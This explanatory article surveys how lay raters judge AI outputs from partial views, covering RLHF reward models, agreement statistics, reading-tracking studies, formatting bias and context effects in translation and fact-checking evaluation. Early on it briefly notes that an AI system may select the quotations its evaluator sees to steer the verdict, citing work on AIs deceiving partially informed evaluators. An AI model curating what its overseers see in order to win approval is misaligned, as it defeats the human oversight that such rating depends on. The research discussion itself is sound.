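# Lay crowd judgement of AI outputs from partial views: aggregation and reliability

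## What is a lay judgement from a partial view, and how is its reliability measured?

Developers of AI systems ask large numbers of people to rate the systems' outputs. Many of these raters have no training in the subject, and they often see only part of the output. Suppose a language model has written a forty-page report on flood defences for a small town. A rater receives one paragraph and is asked whether the whole report is sound. The paragraph is clear and its figures add up, so the rater says yes. But on page 31, which the rater hasn't seen, the report multiplies a yearly maintenance cost by the wrong number of years, and its recommendation depends on the result.

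This person is a lay rater, someone who judges outputs without professional training in their subject. An expert rater, such as a hydraulic engineer in this case, has training or long practice that bears on the quality in question. The rater has a partial view because the paragraph is a fragment. A partial view is access to only part of an output or of the material needed to check it. The "yes" is an individual judgement, which becomes part of a verdict when somebody combines it with other people's judgements under a rule such as majority vote.

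### Four kinds of partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this idea by distinguishing what an AI system did from what a human evaluator observes. Different courses of events can produce the same observation, so the evaluator forms a belief about which one occurred and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. In the flood example, the same paragraph could appear in a sound report or an unsound one, so the rater's "yes" is partly a guess about the other thirty-nine pages.

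The simplest partial view is an excerpt, which an organiser selects by some rule (the first 300 words, a random paragraph, one numbered step of a proof), usually because the whole output would take too long to judge. The rater normally knows that something is missing.

A view can also be partial because the rater sees the whole output but not the source behind it, such as the document that a summary condenses, the web pages that an assistant consulted, or the log of the commands it ran. A complete, well-written summary can still misreport its source. Lang and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the online content that the system read.

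A vendor, an opponent in a debate or the AI system itself may pick the quotations that the rater sees, and may want a particular answer. Those quotations reflect the aims of whoever chose them as well as the content of the report, whereas a paragraph drawn at random is, on average, a fair sample of the report. The rater may not know what those aims are.

Finally, the rater may be shown the whole answer but read only part of it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on that training method, lists among the hazards of collecting human judgements a "prefix bias", in which the beginning of an answer disproportionately influences the choice. Unless the organiser logs scrolling or reading time, a judgement made after two lines looks the same in the data as one made after a full reading. These situations also overlap. For example, someone comparing two long answers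 may read half of each and open none of the cited sources.

The rater's knowledge is a separate matter. A lay rater with all forty pages, the river records and plenty of time may still miss a serious flaw. For example, the report might estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from only twelve years of measurements, which would not look odd to someone who has never made such an estimate. An engineer would probably object on reaching that page, but could not if they had seen only a paragraph from the introduction that does not mention the method.

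If lay raters who see a fragment do worse than experts who see the whole report, the gap could come from the difference in expertise, the partial view, or both. A cleaner design tests both groups with the fragment and with the whole report. Even then, the two factors may interact, since an expert can sometimes infer more about the unseen pages from the same paragraph.

### Where such judgements are used

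Paid annotation is the most organised setting. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models, following detailed written instructions that the buyer and a data vendor agree in advance. These annotators are professional in the sense that they are paid, and they may not be experts on the subject they judge. In a typical interface, the annotator converses with a model, receives two candidate answers and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale allows ties, unlike an eight-point scale. Developers commonly reduce either one to a record of which answer won.

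Members of the public cast similar votes on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website that shows two models' answers side by side and lets visitors pick one or declare a tie. Feedback buttons in chat products let users rate a single answer as good or bad. The operator must decide how to interpret users who press neither button, and some systems count this as approval. Community fact-checking is less closely related. On the social network X, volunteers attach short notes to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. They can rate a note without opening the sources it cites.

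Outsiders can rarely tell how much of an output the raters read. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers gathered them.

### How preference votes train a model

Preference votes shape an AI system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert sets out in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. Next they collect preference votes, each a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, and use them to fit a reward model. This is a second model, usually a language model with a small added layer, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. The standard version, the Bradley-Terry reward model, converts the difference between two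 scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for answer A gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. For each vote, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the answer the rater chose. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model gave that answer 88%, and about 2.13 if it gave it 12%. Training reduces the total penalty, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

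The formula has no term for how much of either answer the rater read or for whether the preferred answer is true. Lambert points out that a chosen answer need only be better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

Some developers collect judgements on smaller units, such as the individual steps in a chain of reasoning. They use these labels, typically "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect", to train process reward models. Each label applies only to its own step, so a step can be labelled correct even if the argument leads to a wrong answer. Language models now make many of the judgements that people used to make, although Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

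### Measures of accuracy and agreement

To measure how good a rater is, an evaluator needs a reference judgement to score the rater against. This is either a known fact or the agreed view of experts who saw everything. In an invented example, two lay raters, A and B, see the same single paragraph from each of 100 reports and call each report sound or unsound. According to the reference judgement, 20 of the reports are unsound.

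| Rater A's answer | Rater B's answer | Reports unsound by the reference | Reports sound by the reference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound | Unsound | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Unsound | Sound | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sound | Unsound | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | Sound | 12 | 75 | 87 |
| Total | | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Rater A calls 12 reports unsound and is right about 8 of them. Taking "unsound" as the category to detect, four measures describe A's performance:

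- Accuracy is the share of all judgements that match the reference: (8 + 76) / 100, or 84%.
- Precision is the share of A's "unsound" calls that are right: 8 / 12, or 67%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of the unsound reports that A catches: 8 / 20, or 40%.
- Specificity is the share of the sound reports that A correctly passes: 76 / 80, or 95%.

Accuracy on its own is a poor guide whenever one category is much more common than the other, which is normal for a checker looking for occasional serious faults. If 80% of reports are sound, a rater who approves every report unread will have an accuracy of 80%, only four points below a rater who scores 84%, but will catch no faults and so have a recall of zero.

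Precision also depends on how common the faults are. Suppose A has the same recall and specificity, but only 20 reports in 1,000 are unsound. A then catches 8 of the 20 and raises 49 false alarms among the 980 sound reports, so precision falls from 67% to 14%. The scores also depend on which category the evaluator sets out to detect. If the aim is to find sound reports, the same judgements in the original table give A a recall of 95% and a precision of 86%.

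Percentage agreement is a different measure. It is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, here (11 + 87) / 100, or 98%. Raters would agree on some items even if both were guessing. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people who pick evenly at random agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement is much higher when the categories are uneven. If each rater puts 95% of items in one category and 5% in the other, they would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance.

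Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement comes from how often each rater uses each category. A and B each say "unsound" 12% of the time and "sound" 88% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.789 of the reports. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.91. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and negative values mean less. This form of kappa compares two raters. Related coefficients for larger groups, such as Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, rest on somewhat different assumptions about chance, so anyone reporting "kappa" should specify which coefficient they mean.

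A kappa of 0.91 is high by almost any standard, yet A and B both approve 12 of the 20 unsound reports because the faults are on pages that neither of them saw. Mistakes that raters tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors. Kappa cannot detect them because its formula does not include the reference judgement. If B had received a different paragraph from each report, the two raters might well have agreed less and caught more faults between them.

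Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, separates reliability, the consistency of an instrument, from validity, its correctness against a standard. In his example, a mercury thermometer that repeats its readings to within 0.1°C is more reliable than an infrared one that repeats them to within 0.4°C. If the mercury thermometer's scale is printed two degrees too high, its readings will be consistent but wrong. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about people. Two observers may share a prejudice and both be mistaken, so high agreement does not show that raters are right. When raters contradict each other, though, at least one of them is wrong or the instructions do not suit the material.

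When raters give scores, say from 1 to 10, the usual counterpart of kappa is the intraclass correlation. In its basic form, it is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from differences between raters or random error. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms and ask researchers to state which one they used, because the choice can change the result a lot. If one rater always scores two points above another, a form that measures consistency shows perfect reliability, while a form that measures absolute agreement gives a lower value. Some forms describe the reliability of a single rater and others that of the average of several raters, which is normally higher for the same ratings.

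### When the experts disagree

All the accuracy figures above assume the reference judgement is correct. That assumption is safe for the arithmetic slip on page 31, because anyone can redo the multiplication. But competent engineers may disagree about whether the report's recommendation is sound.

Organisers can reach a single answer even when judges disagree. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which experts label a varied set of model responses under a written protocol, and the organisers measure the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. A senior expert settles individual disputes, and persistent ones go to a larger group that works from the same guidelines. However, a single final label does not show whether the experts were unanimous or narrowly split.

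Labelling can permanently discard information about uncertainty. *Position* (2026), a paper on how people construct the labels that machine learning treats as true, cites a well-known mushroom dataset whose labels derive from a field guide. The dataset has two categories, edible and poisonous, and no longer records which mushrooms were of unknown edibility. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) finds a similar problem with bone marrow samples, which specialists read using slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. A majority vote among the specialists hides these differences. A system that scores 94% against the resulting labels matches them 94% of the time, but it may not be right about 94% of patients.

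Disagreement also limits the score anyone can reach. If 60% of qualified experts would give one answer on every item and 40% the other, a new expert from the same profession will match the majority label on about 60% of items, even if fully competent. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when labels vary this much, an independent expert has almost no chance of a high score, and the test may fail to separate experts from people answering at random. Chance-corrected coefficients do not remove this limit.

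Small errors in the reference can change the measures a lot. Suppose the experts had overlooked faults in the four reports that they judged sound and A called unsound. Correcting the reference would raise A's precision from 67% to 100% and A's recall from 40% to 50%. The experts must also have had the full view. If they had worked from the same paragraph as the lay raters, they would not have seen page 31 either, and the lay raters' approval would have counted as correct.

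Lay raters' accuracy is easier to interpret when an expert who did not help create the reference labels is also scored against them. A lay rater who scores 84% is far below an expert who scores 98% but close to one who scores 86%.

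## How much of an answer do raters read when all of it is shown?

A preference vote usually comes without a record of what the rater read before voting. To get that record, researchers have to track the rater's mouse or eye movements.

### Mouse tracking with short answers

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) describes PreferRead, a dataset that pairs preference votes with records of how people read. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of answers from an existing collection of conversations with an AI assistant and recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person earned $3 for completing a tutorial and judging ten pairs. Three people judged each pair. Participants had to be native English speakers but needed no knowledge of the subjects discussed.

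The screen showed a prompt and two answers as blurred text. Words became legible only where the participant moved the mouse, and the software logged how long the pointer stayed on each one. A word counted as read if the pointer rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. The texts were fairly short. A prompt and its two answers together averaged 356 words, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the conversations.

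Participants covered 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompts. Readers pass over words such as "the" too quickly to register, so not all of the uncovered words were missed. The count of skipped words is more informative. On average, participants skipped 21.71 words in the answer they rejected and 15.63 in the one they chose, or roughly 16% and 11% of an average answer of about 136 words. De Langis and colleagues do not define a skipped word separately, but their criterion must be stricter than a lack of coverage, since the uncovered 45% of an average answer would be about 60 words.

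Raters rarely skipped text at the beginning of an answer but skipped more towards the end, especially in answers they rejected. De Langis and colleagues conjecture that people often recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. Reading less of an answer could also make people more likely to reject it, because they have found fewer reasons to choose it. Either way, a mistake in the last paragraph is less likely to affect the vote than the same mistake in the first.

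Participants also went back to the prompt or an answer in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4% of trials and to the one they rejected in 25.4%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% finished on their chosen answer, which looks more like confirming a decision than testing it.

The three people judging a pair often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for larger groups, was only 0.25. Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth more between the two answers and read about 7% more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. These patterns suggest that long deliberation often reflects a close or confusing choice.

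Raters who agreed covered 58% of the words, and those who did not covered 57%. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm annotation quality. However, the study had no reference judgement, so it could only measure agreement. Two raters who skip the end of an answer can agree and both miss an error there, just as raters A and B approved the same unsound flood reports.

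The blurred display may have changed how people read. In a pilot survey, 20 of 68 respondents commented on the mouse tracking. Seven complained, mainly that it slowed them down, and eight liked it, some because the small window of legible text helped them concentrate. Slower reading could lead people to skip more, because each sentence takes longer. The blur also prevents readers from glancing ahead to find the important part of a page, as they normally would. However, the instructions were to read both answers carefully, so participants may have been more thorough than ordinary annotators. Earlier psychological studies found that mouse tracking matches eye tracking well, but their participants read only one or two sentences at a time.

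*OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people choosing between fully legible answers. It also found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected answers, so some difference appears even without mouse tracking. Crowd workers may read less carefully than these participants, who all had at least a master's degree and could decline up to 15 of 45 prompts that they felt unqualified to judge.

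### Gaze and scrolling with longer answers

Few chat users press a feedback button, so Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, looked for signs of preference in ordinary behaviour. For their dataset, IFLLM, 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, asked language models 1,336 questions. The workers chose topics they had probably heard of but did not know well, and asked at least three questions about each. They then either compared two answers side by side or scored a single one. Every tenth of a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking.

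On average, people paid most attention to the early part of an answer. They finished short answers quickly and reread them, but with long answers they spent more of their time near the beginning and advanced slowly. Attention also depended on which side of the screen the answer was on. In the right-hand answer, people looked mostly at the opening words, while in the left-hand one they looked mostly at the end of the first line and the beginnings of the next few. They also read the left-hand answer faster.

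People varied widely around these averages. Some read steadily to the end, some turned back partway, and some barely read the answer. Chang and colleagues do not report how many people were in each group, and the last group is probably underrepresented in their final data. They flagged 39 of the original 83 workers for looking too little at the answers or viewing too few of the characters, and removed the 24 whose written summaries were also weak.

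Chang and colleagues then tried to predict which of two answers a worker would prefer. Models given only the question and the two answers were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The answers came from capable language models and rarely contained errors that a newcomer to the topic would notice, so the text offered few clues. Adding mouse and gaze records raised accuracy to 64%.

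The improvement makes sense because people tend to spend longer on an answer they like and read further into it, so the record captures some of the choice as they make it. Mouse data were particularly useful for long answers, because the pointer has to be in the text box for the reader to scroll. Accuracy fell to 61% without mouse data and to 63% without gaze data. The 64% may be slightly too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements partly using the same comparisons they later tested the model on. A version that used every measurement reached 61%.

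A model can predict which answer a worker will prefer without detecting which answer is better. If a worker lingers over a fluent answer that contains a false date and then votes for it, a model that predicts the vote counts as correct. IFLLM has no reference judgement that would expose the error.

In a further experiment by Chang and colleagues, predicting workers' votes more accurately did not reliably lead to better answers, at least as graded by a language model. They used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and the grader scored the results from 1 to 10. The most accurate predictor, at 64%, raised the average grade by 0.19 points. The version without gaze data was slightly less accurate but raised it by 0.35. Text-only predictions raised it by 0.12, and the workers' own votes raised it by 0.11. The researchers checked the grader against people on only 30 prompts.

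### Reading time when an answer contains an error

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how long 180 people spent on answers with and without planted errors. Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds or renting a flat, with a list of requirements beside the chat. The answers were about 200 words long. One of the three met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. In the smart-lock task, for example, the user needed the lock installed within a week, but the faulty answer proposed a two-week plan.

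The assistant answered half of the participants directly and first asked the other half two clarifying questions about their preferences. Participants who received direct answers spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing each one, compared with 55.0 seconds for those who were asked questions. Both groups saw the same mixture of sound and faulty answers, so the questions caused this difference rather than the errors.

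Errors seem to have had little effect on reading time. The group that answered questions spent an average of 53.3 seconds on sound answers and about 56 seconds on faulty ones (calculated from the reported means). Zheng and colleagues found no significant difference. The other group averaged 75.5 and about 83 seconds, but the researchers report no separate test of that difference.

This makes sense if an error can slow only readers who recognise it, because many participants did not recognise the errors. Participants accepted 39% of faulty answers unchanged when the assistant had asked no questions and 52% when it had. After the researchers explained each planted error, participants in the first group said they had noticed 50% of the errors, and those in the second said 40%. Hindsight may inflate both figures, because participants' earlier change requests correctly named only 38% and 30%.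 Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant.

The errors were also relatively easy to find, since raters only had to check the answer against a list of requirements on the same screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement but only one identified a factual error, which required checking a source. Zheng and colleagues therefore used only broken requirements in the main study.

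The clarifying questions also affected where participants found faults. They accepted 72% of faulty paragraphs on matters the assistant had asked about, compared with 59% on other matters. Someone who had just told the assistant that they wanted to fit the lock themselves might see that preference respected and overlook the late delivery. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who have answered a question feel the matter is settled. However, the paragraphs also matched participants' stated preferences, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

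More reading would not have prevented every bad acceptance, because participants left the faulty paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error. Time on a page is also only a rough measure of reading, and participants did not have to use the lock or live in the flat they chose.

### Length, formatting and opening words

If raters leave part of an answer unread, features they can take in quickly may carry more weight. One way to examine this is with votes from compar:IA, a French government website that had collected more than 250,000 of them by February 2026. Visitors type any question they like, see answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote for one (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026). They are unpaid and need no account, and many use the site in schools and universities.

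*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of the French-language votes in which the visitor picked a winner. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula. The paper added terms for differences between the two answers in length, formatting and language, to estimate how each feature relates to winning after accounting for which models wrote the answers. The table gives the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature.

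| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

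These effects are modest for any single vote. Raising even odds by 11% means the answer with more bold text wins 52.6% of the time instead of 50%. Most of the formatting estimates shrink when other features are added, because long answers also tend to contain more headings, lists and bold text, so the estimate for one feature alone includes some of the others' effects. Length mattered much more among short answers, where the increase was 44.6%, than among long ones, where it was 6.3%.

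Vocabulary variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, measured within a moving 50-word window. Voters would have to read an answer to notice varied vocabulary, unlike bold text, so its strong association with winning suggests that many voters read a fair amount. However, varied vocabulary may simply accompany more specific content.

Formatting also mattered less when visitors exchanged several messages with the models before voting. In the formatting-only analysis, bold text raised the odds by 30.1% after a single question and by 7.4% after a longer conversation. The association with vocabulary variety hardly changed. People may rely less on appearance once they have seen more of what a model can do, or the visitors who choose to continue may differ in other ways. The site's data don't record how much visitors read, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn that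 a vote after a single question isn't necessarily careless.

Evidence about opening words is less direct. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the ends off answers in existing preference datasets and trained reward models on what remained. With one dataset, a reward model picked the better answer in 75.85% of test cases when trained on whole answers, 76.35% when trained on the first 40% of each answer, and 69.92% when trained on the first quarter. With another dataset, the figures were 72.16% for the first half and 65.96% for the full text.

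The opening thus contains most of what a reward model needs to reproduce the recorded preferences. This could be because raters judged mainly by the opening, or because they read everything and good answers usually started well. Qi and colleagues shortened the text given to the reward models, not the text shown to raters, so their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Bias or real merit

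Raters may have good reason to prefer long or well-formatted answers. A longer answer may be more complete, and headings and bold text can help a reader find the main points. Better models may also organise their answers better. On compar:IA, models that used more formatting tended to receive higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Because the ratings come from the same votes that formatting may have influenced, this correlation could mean that formatting attracts votes or that better models use more of it.

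If formatting were only a distraction, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many such tests, for the 38 models that appear in both. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered this to 0.703, and adjusting for length and language as well lowered it to 0.635. Both changes are within the margin of error, so they don't show that adjustment makes the ranking more or less accurate. The index is an imperfect standard, since an answer can be more useful to a visitor without coming from a more capable model.

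Bold text appears to raise an answer's odds of winning a vote by 29.1% before adjusting for which model wrote the answer. Much of that increase comes from lasting differences between models, and it falls to 11.0% after adjusting for the models and the other measured features. The remaining increase could still reflect correctness or relevance, which the analysis did not measure.

Separating the effects of appearance and content requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close for word choice. Participants chose between variants of a text, one of which contained more of the words that training on human feedback had probably made more common in AI writing. They preferred that variant 52.4% of the time, but only 46.6% of the time when it contained the word "nuanced", perhaps because the word had become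 conspicuous. Word choice can evidently shift votes by a few percentage points, although changing words may also slightly change the meaning.

Zilinskas and colleagues propose that vote-collecting websites randomly add or remove bold text and headings without changing the wording. They also suggest recording scrolling and reading time, with users' consent, to find out whether formatting guides readers through an answer or only influences their choice.

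## When is a fragment enough to judge by?

Leaving part of an answer unread does no harm if the missing part would not have changed the judgement. Researchers can test this by having people judge the same material with less and more context. Machine translation is a good place to start, because its evaluators traditionally scored one sentence at a time.

### Translations judged by sentence and by document

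In 2018, researchers announced that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowd workers had scored single sentences from both, and the average scores did not differ significantly. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) tested whether the lack of context could explain this result. Eight professional translators, each with at least three years' experience, judged the same human and machine translations. Four saw the Chinese text beside the English and judged adequacy, or how well the English conveyed the meaning of the Chinese. The other four saw only the English and judged fluency.

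Each translator compared the human and machine translations of whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences, and of single sentences. They could also declare a tie, but the table leaves out ties.

| Quality judged | Material shown | Comparisons with a winner | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Single sentences | 189 | 86 (46%) |
| Adequacy | Whole articles | 178 | 104 (58%) |
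| Fluency | Single sentences | 172 | 106 (62%) |
| Fluency | Whole articles | 143 | 99 (69%) |

When raters judged adequacy, they had no significant preference between the human and machine translations if they saw single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translation if they saw whole articles. When they judged fluency, they preferred the human translation in both cases. Single sentences were therefore enough to judge which translation read better, but not which was closer to the original.

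One article was about an app that the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A bilingual rater could spot the "Twitter" mistake from one sentence, because the Chinese name refers to WeChat. But "WeChat Move" looks like a reasonable name for an app until the reader sees the other two.

All the raters were professionals, so a lack of expertise does not explain why they found sentences harder to tell apart. However, the study was small, and the sentence results come from only four of the eight translators, because the other four had also judged articles containing some of the same sentences. Agreement was low, with kappas between 0.13 and 0.32. The study had no independent reference judgement, so the whole-article results are more accurate only if the human translations were better,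 as Läubli and colleagues assumed. The machine also translated each sentence separately and had no way to keep a name consistent. Systems that process a whole document at once may make fewer such mistakes.

### Context on the screen and context in the score

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a large comparison of translation systems and has moved towards whole documents. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for most languages, professional translators used a method called Error Span Annotation. They saw each segment, usually a paragraph of about 100 words, in its document, marked errors as minor or major, and scored the segment from 0 to 100. The organisers then averaged these scores to rank the systems.

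Some raters still had a partial view. For English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, the organisers used a more detailed method and cut each document to at most 12 source sentences because they worried that long documents would tire the raters. They also divided literary texts into chunks of similar length and treated each chunk as a separate document. The English literary text was two chapters of a story, almost 10,000 words long. A rater could not tell from one chunk whether a character's name had changed since the previous chapter.

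Literary texts also received the highest scores in the campaign, although continuity presumably matters more in a story than in a news item. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because they selected the news and social media texts for difficulty but not the literary ones. They also suggest that asking people to mark errors may reward a translation that has no definite mistakes but loses the author's voice.

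In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the document affects translation scores. Ten professional translators made 18,420 judgements of English-to-Korean translations using Error Span Annotation. They saw some segments alone, some in a coherent document translated by a single system, and some in a mixed document that combined several systems' translations. Names, terminology and formality could change from one segment to the next in the mixed documents.

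| Measure | Segment alone | Coherent document | Mixed document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (0–100) | 85.56 | 86.11 | 86.93 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.36 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| Seconds spent per segment | 76 | 61 | 56 |

The mixed documents scored slightly higher than the coherent ones, whereas a penalty for inconsistency would have lowered their scores. The difference was within the three-point margin that the researchers had set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. Raters also did not mark more errors where one system's work met another's. In both kinds of document, about half of the marked errors were near the beginning or end of a segment.

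People could see the inconsistency when asked about it. In a separate test, three raters compared coherent and mixed versions of the same passages to decide which read like the work of a single translator. They picked the coherent version in 87.3% of trials. Kim and colleagues therefore blame the scoring form, which has a space for each segment's score but nowhere to record that the segments do not fit together.

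The context influenced how raters worked. Scores for segments shown alone explained 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents, but only 20% for coherent ones. Kim and colleagues infer that raters used the context when it made sense and otherwise judged each segment separately. Random differences between raters could also weaken the link between the two sets of scores, although the pattern of agreement makes this less likely.

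The form of the judgement may also explain why Läubli and colleagues found an effect of context and Kim and colleagues did not. The translators in 2018 made one choice about each article, so a single app called by three different names could decide their vote. An average of segment scores has no obvious way to reflect that kind of inconsistency. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different languages and systems. The later study also did not test every fault that context can reveal, since mixing translations disrupts consistency but does not create omissions or mistranslated pronouns.

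Isolated segments produced almost the same ranking of systems as segments in coherent documents, with a Kendall's tau of 0.895 (1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated). A fragment was therefore enough to reproduce the ranking the form gave for segments in context, but not to find out which systems wrote consistent documents.

Raters can also get context from other answers to the same question. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored English-to-Japanese translations from nine systems and a human, with between one and four versions on the screen. Showing three versions at a time worked best overall. Compared with showing one, it cut the average time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and the average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. The human translation rose from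 fifth of ten to third.

Zouhar and colleagues argue that finding a mistake in one translation helps people find mistakes in the others. However, raters marked fewer errors per segment when they saw three translations (1.5) than when they saw one (1.9), and the study had no list of known errors to check either figure against. The WMT organisers planned to collect their 2026 scores in this way, with the document visible and three translations side by side (WMT, 2026).

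### News judged from its opening

News is a more favourable case for fragments. Allen, Arechar, Pennycook and Rand (2021) asked politically balanced groups of lay raters to judge news stories from only the headline and lede (the opening sentence or paragraph), then compared their ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. *Crowdsourced Fact-checking*, a review and replication by La Barbera, Maddalena and colleagues (2024), reports that the groups' ratings correlated with the professionals' decisions. The groups were 82.6% accurate when the task was only to separate true from false.

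A headline and lede may be enough to judge a news story by, because they usually contain its main claim. A reader who knows a little about the subject can often tell whether that claim is likely, and reading the rest of the story may not change their opinion. The headline and lede are also what many people see when a story circulates online, so a verdict on them is useful in itself.

But the crowd's verdict applies only to the claim in the fragment. An article with an accurate headline can still contain an invented quotation further down, and people who read only the headline won't find it, however many of them there are. The accuracy figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the stories were true.

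Other studies of lay fact-checking have had much weaker results. La Barbera and colleagues list three with accuracies of 57.1%, 58.0% and 62.7%, and one with 84.1%. They suggest several reasons for the spread, including where people were recruited, how hard the statements were and how fine the rating scale was. Workload may also have mattered, since each person in two of the weaker studies made 99 assessments. With so many differences, the good result from headlines cannot show that the rest of an article is unnecessary. Testing that would require the same kind of raters to judge the same stories from the full text.

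*Searching for or reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers' misinformation judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of adding evidence to what raters see. Liberal and conservative raters judged whether 374 news-like articles were misleading. One group viewed only the article. Another first searched for evidence and supplied a link to the best they found. A third group reviewed the links those searchers had collected, without searching themselves.

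Both kinds of research reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. Individual searching did the most to align lay judgements with those of journalists. When raters searched individually, a panel of 16 or more lay raters matched a journalist's ratings better than a panel of three other journalists did.

The result is strong for lay raters, but the comparison between panels does not show how much searching contributed, because the lay panel was also larger and an average of 16 ratings contains less random error than an average of three. The evidence that searching helped comes from the comparison between conditions, where raters who searched agreed more closely with journalists than raters who only viewed the article.

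The raters who did no research could see the article but not the evidence needed to check it. More text from the article would not necessarily have helped, since a false story can be consistent from start to finish. Reviewing other people's links supplied some of the missing evidence, but less effectively than searching. People who search may think harder about the claim, or they may find useful pages that nobody submitted. The difference between the conditions does not show which explanation is right.

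### Long summaries judged in small units

A rater checking a long summary needs its source, which may be far longer. *LongEval* (2023), a set of guidelines for judging whether summaries are faithful to their sources, surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of model-written summaries.

The guidelines recommend judging smaller units, such as clauses. In tests on two collections of long summaries, this reduced the variation between raters' faithfulness scores, in one case lowering the standard deviation from 18.5 to 6.8. This is probably because raters who give a whole summary a single score must each decide how much every error matters, so two people could find the same three errors and give scores of 60 and 85. If they instead mark each clause as supported or unsupported, the score is the share of supported clauses.

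A clause is a small fragment of the summary, but the rater can still check it against the source. This is quite different from judging a paragraph of the flood report without the river records. The lower variation shows only that the raters agreed more closely.

*LongEval* also considers how to reduce the workload while keeping scores accurate. One way is to judge only a random sample of the clauses, and some arithmetic shows when this should work. Suppose a summary has 40 clauses, of which 32 are supported, so its true score is 80%. A rater judges 20 clauses picked at random and makes no mistakes. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's score and the true score, is:

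√[(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) × (40 − 20) / (40 − 1)] = 0.064

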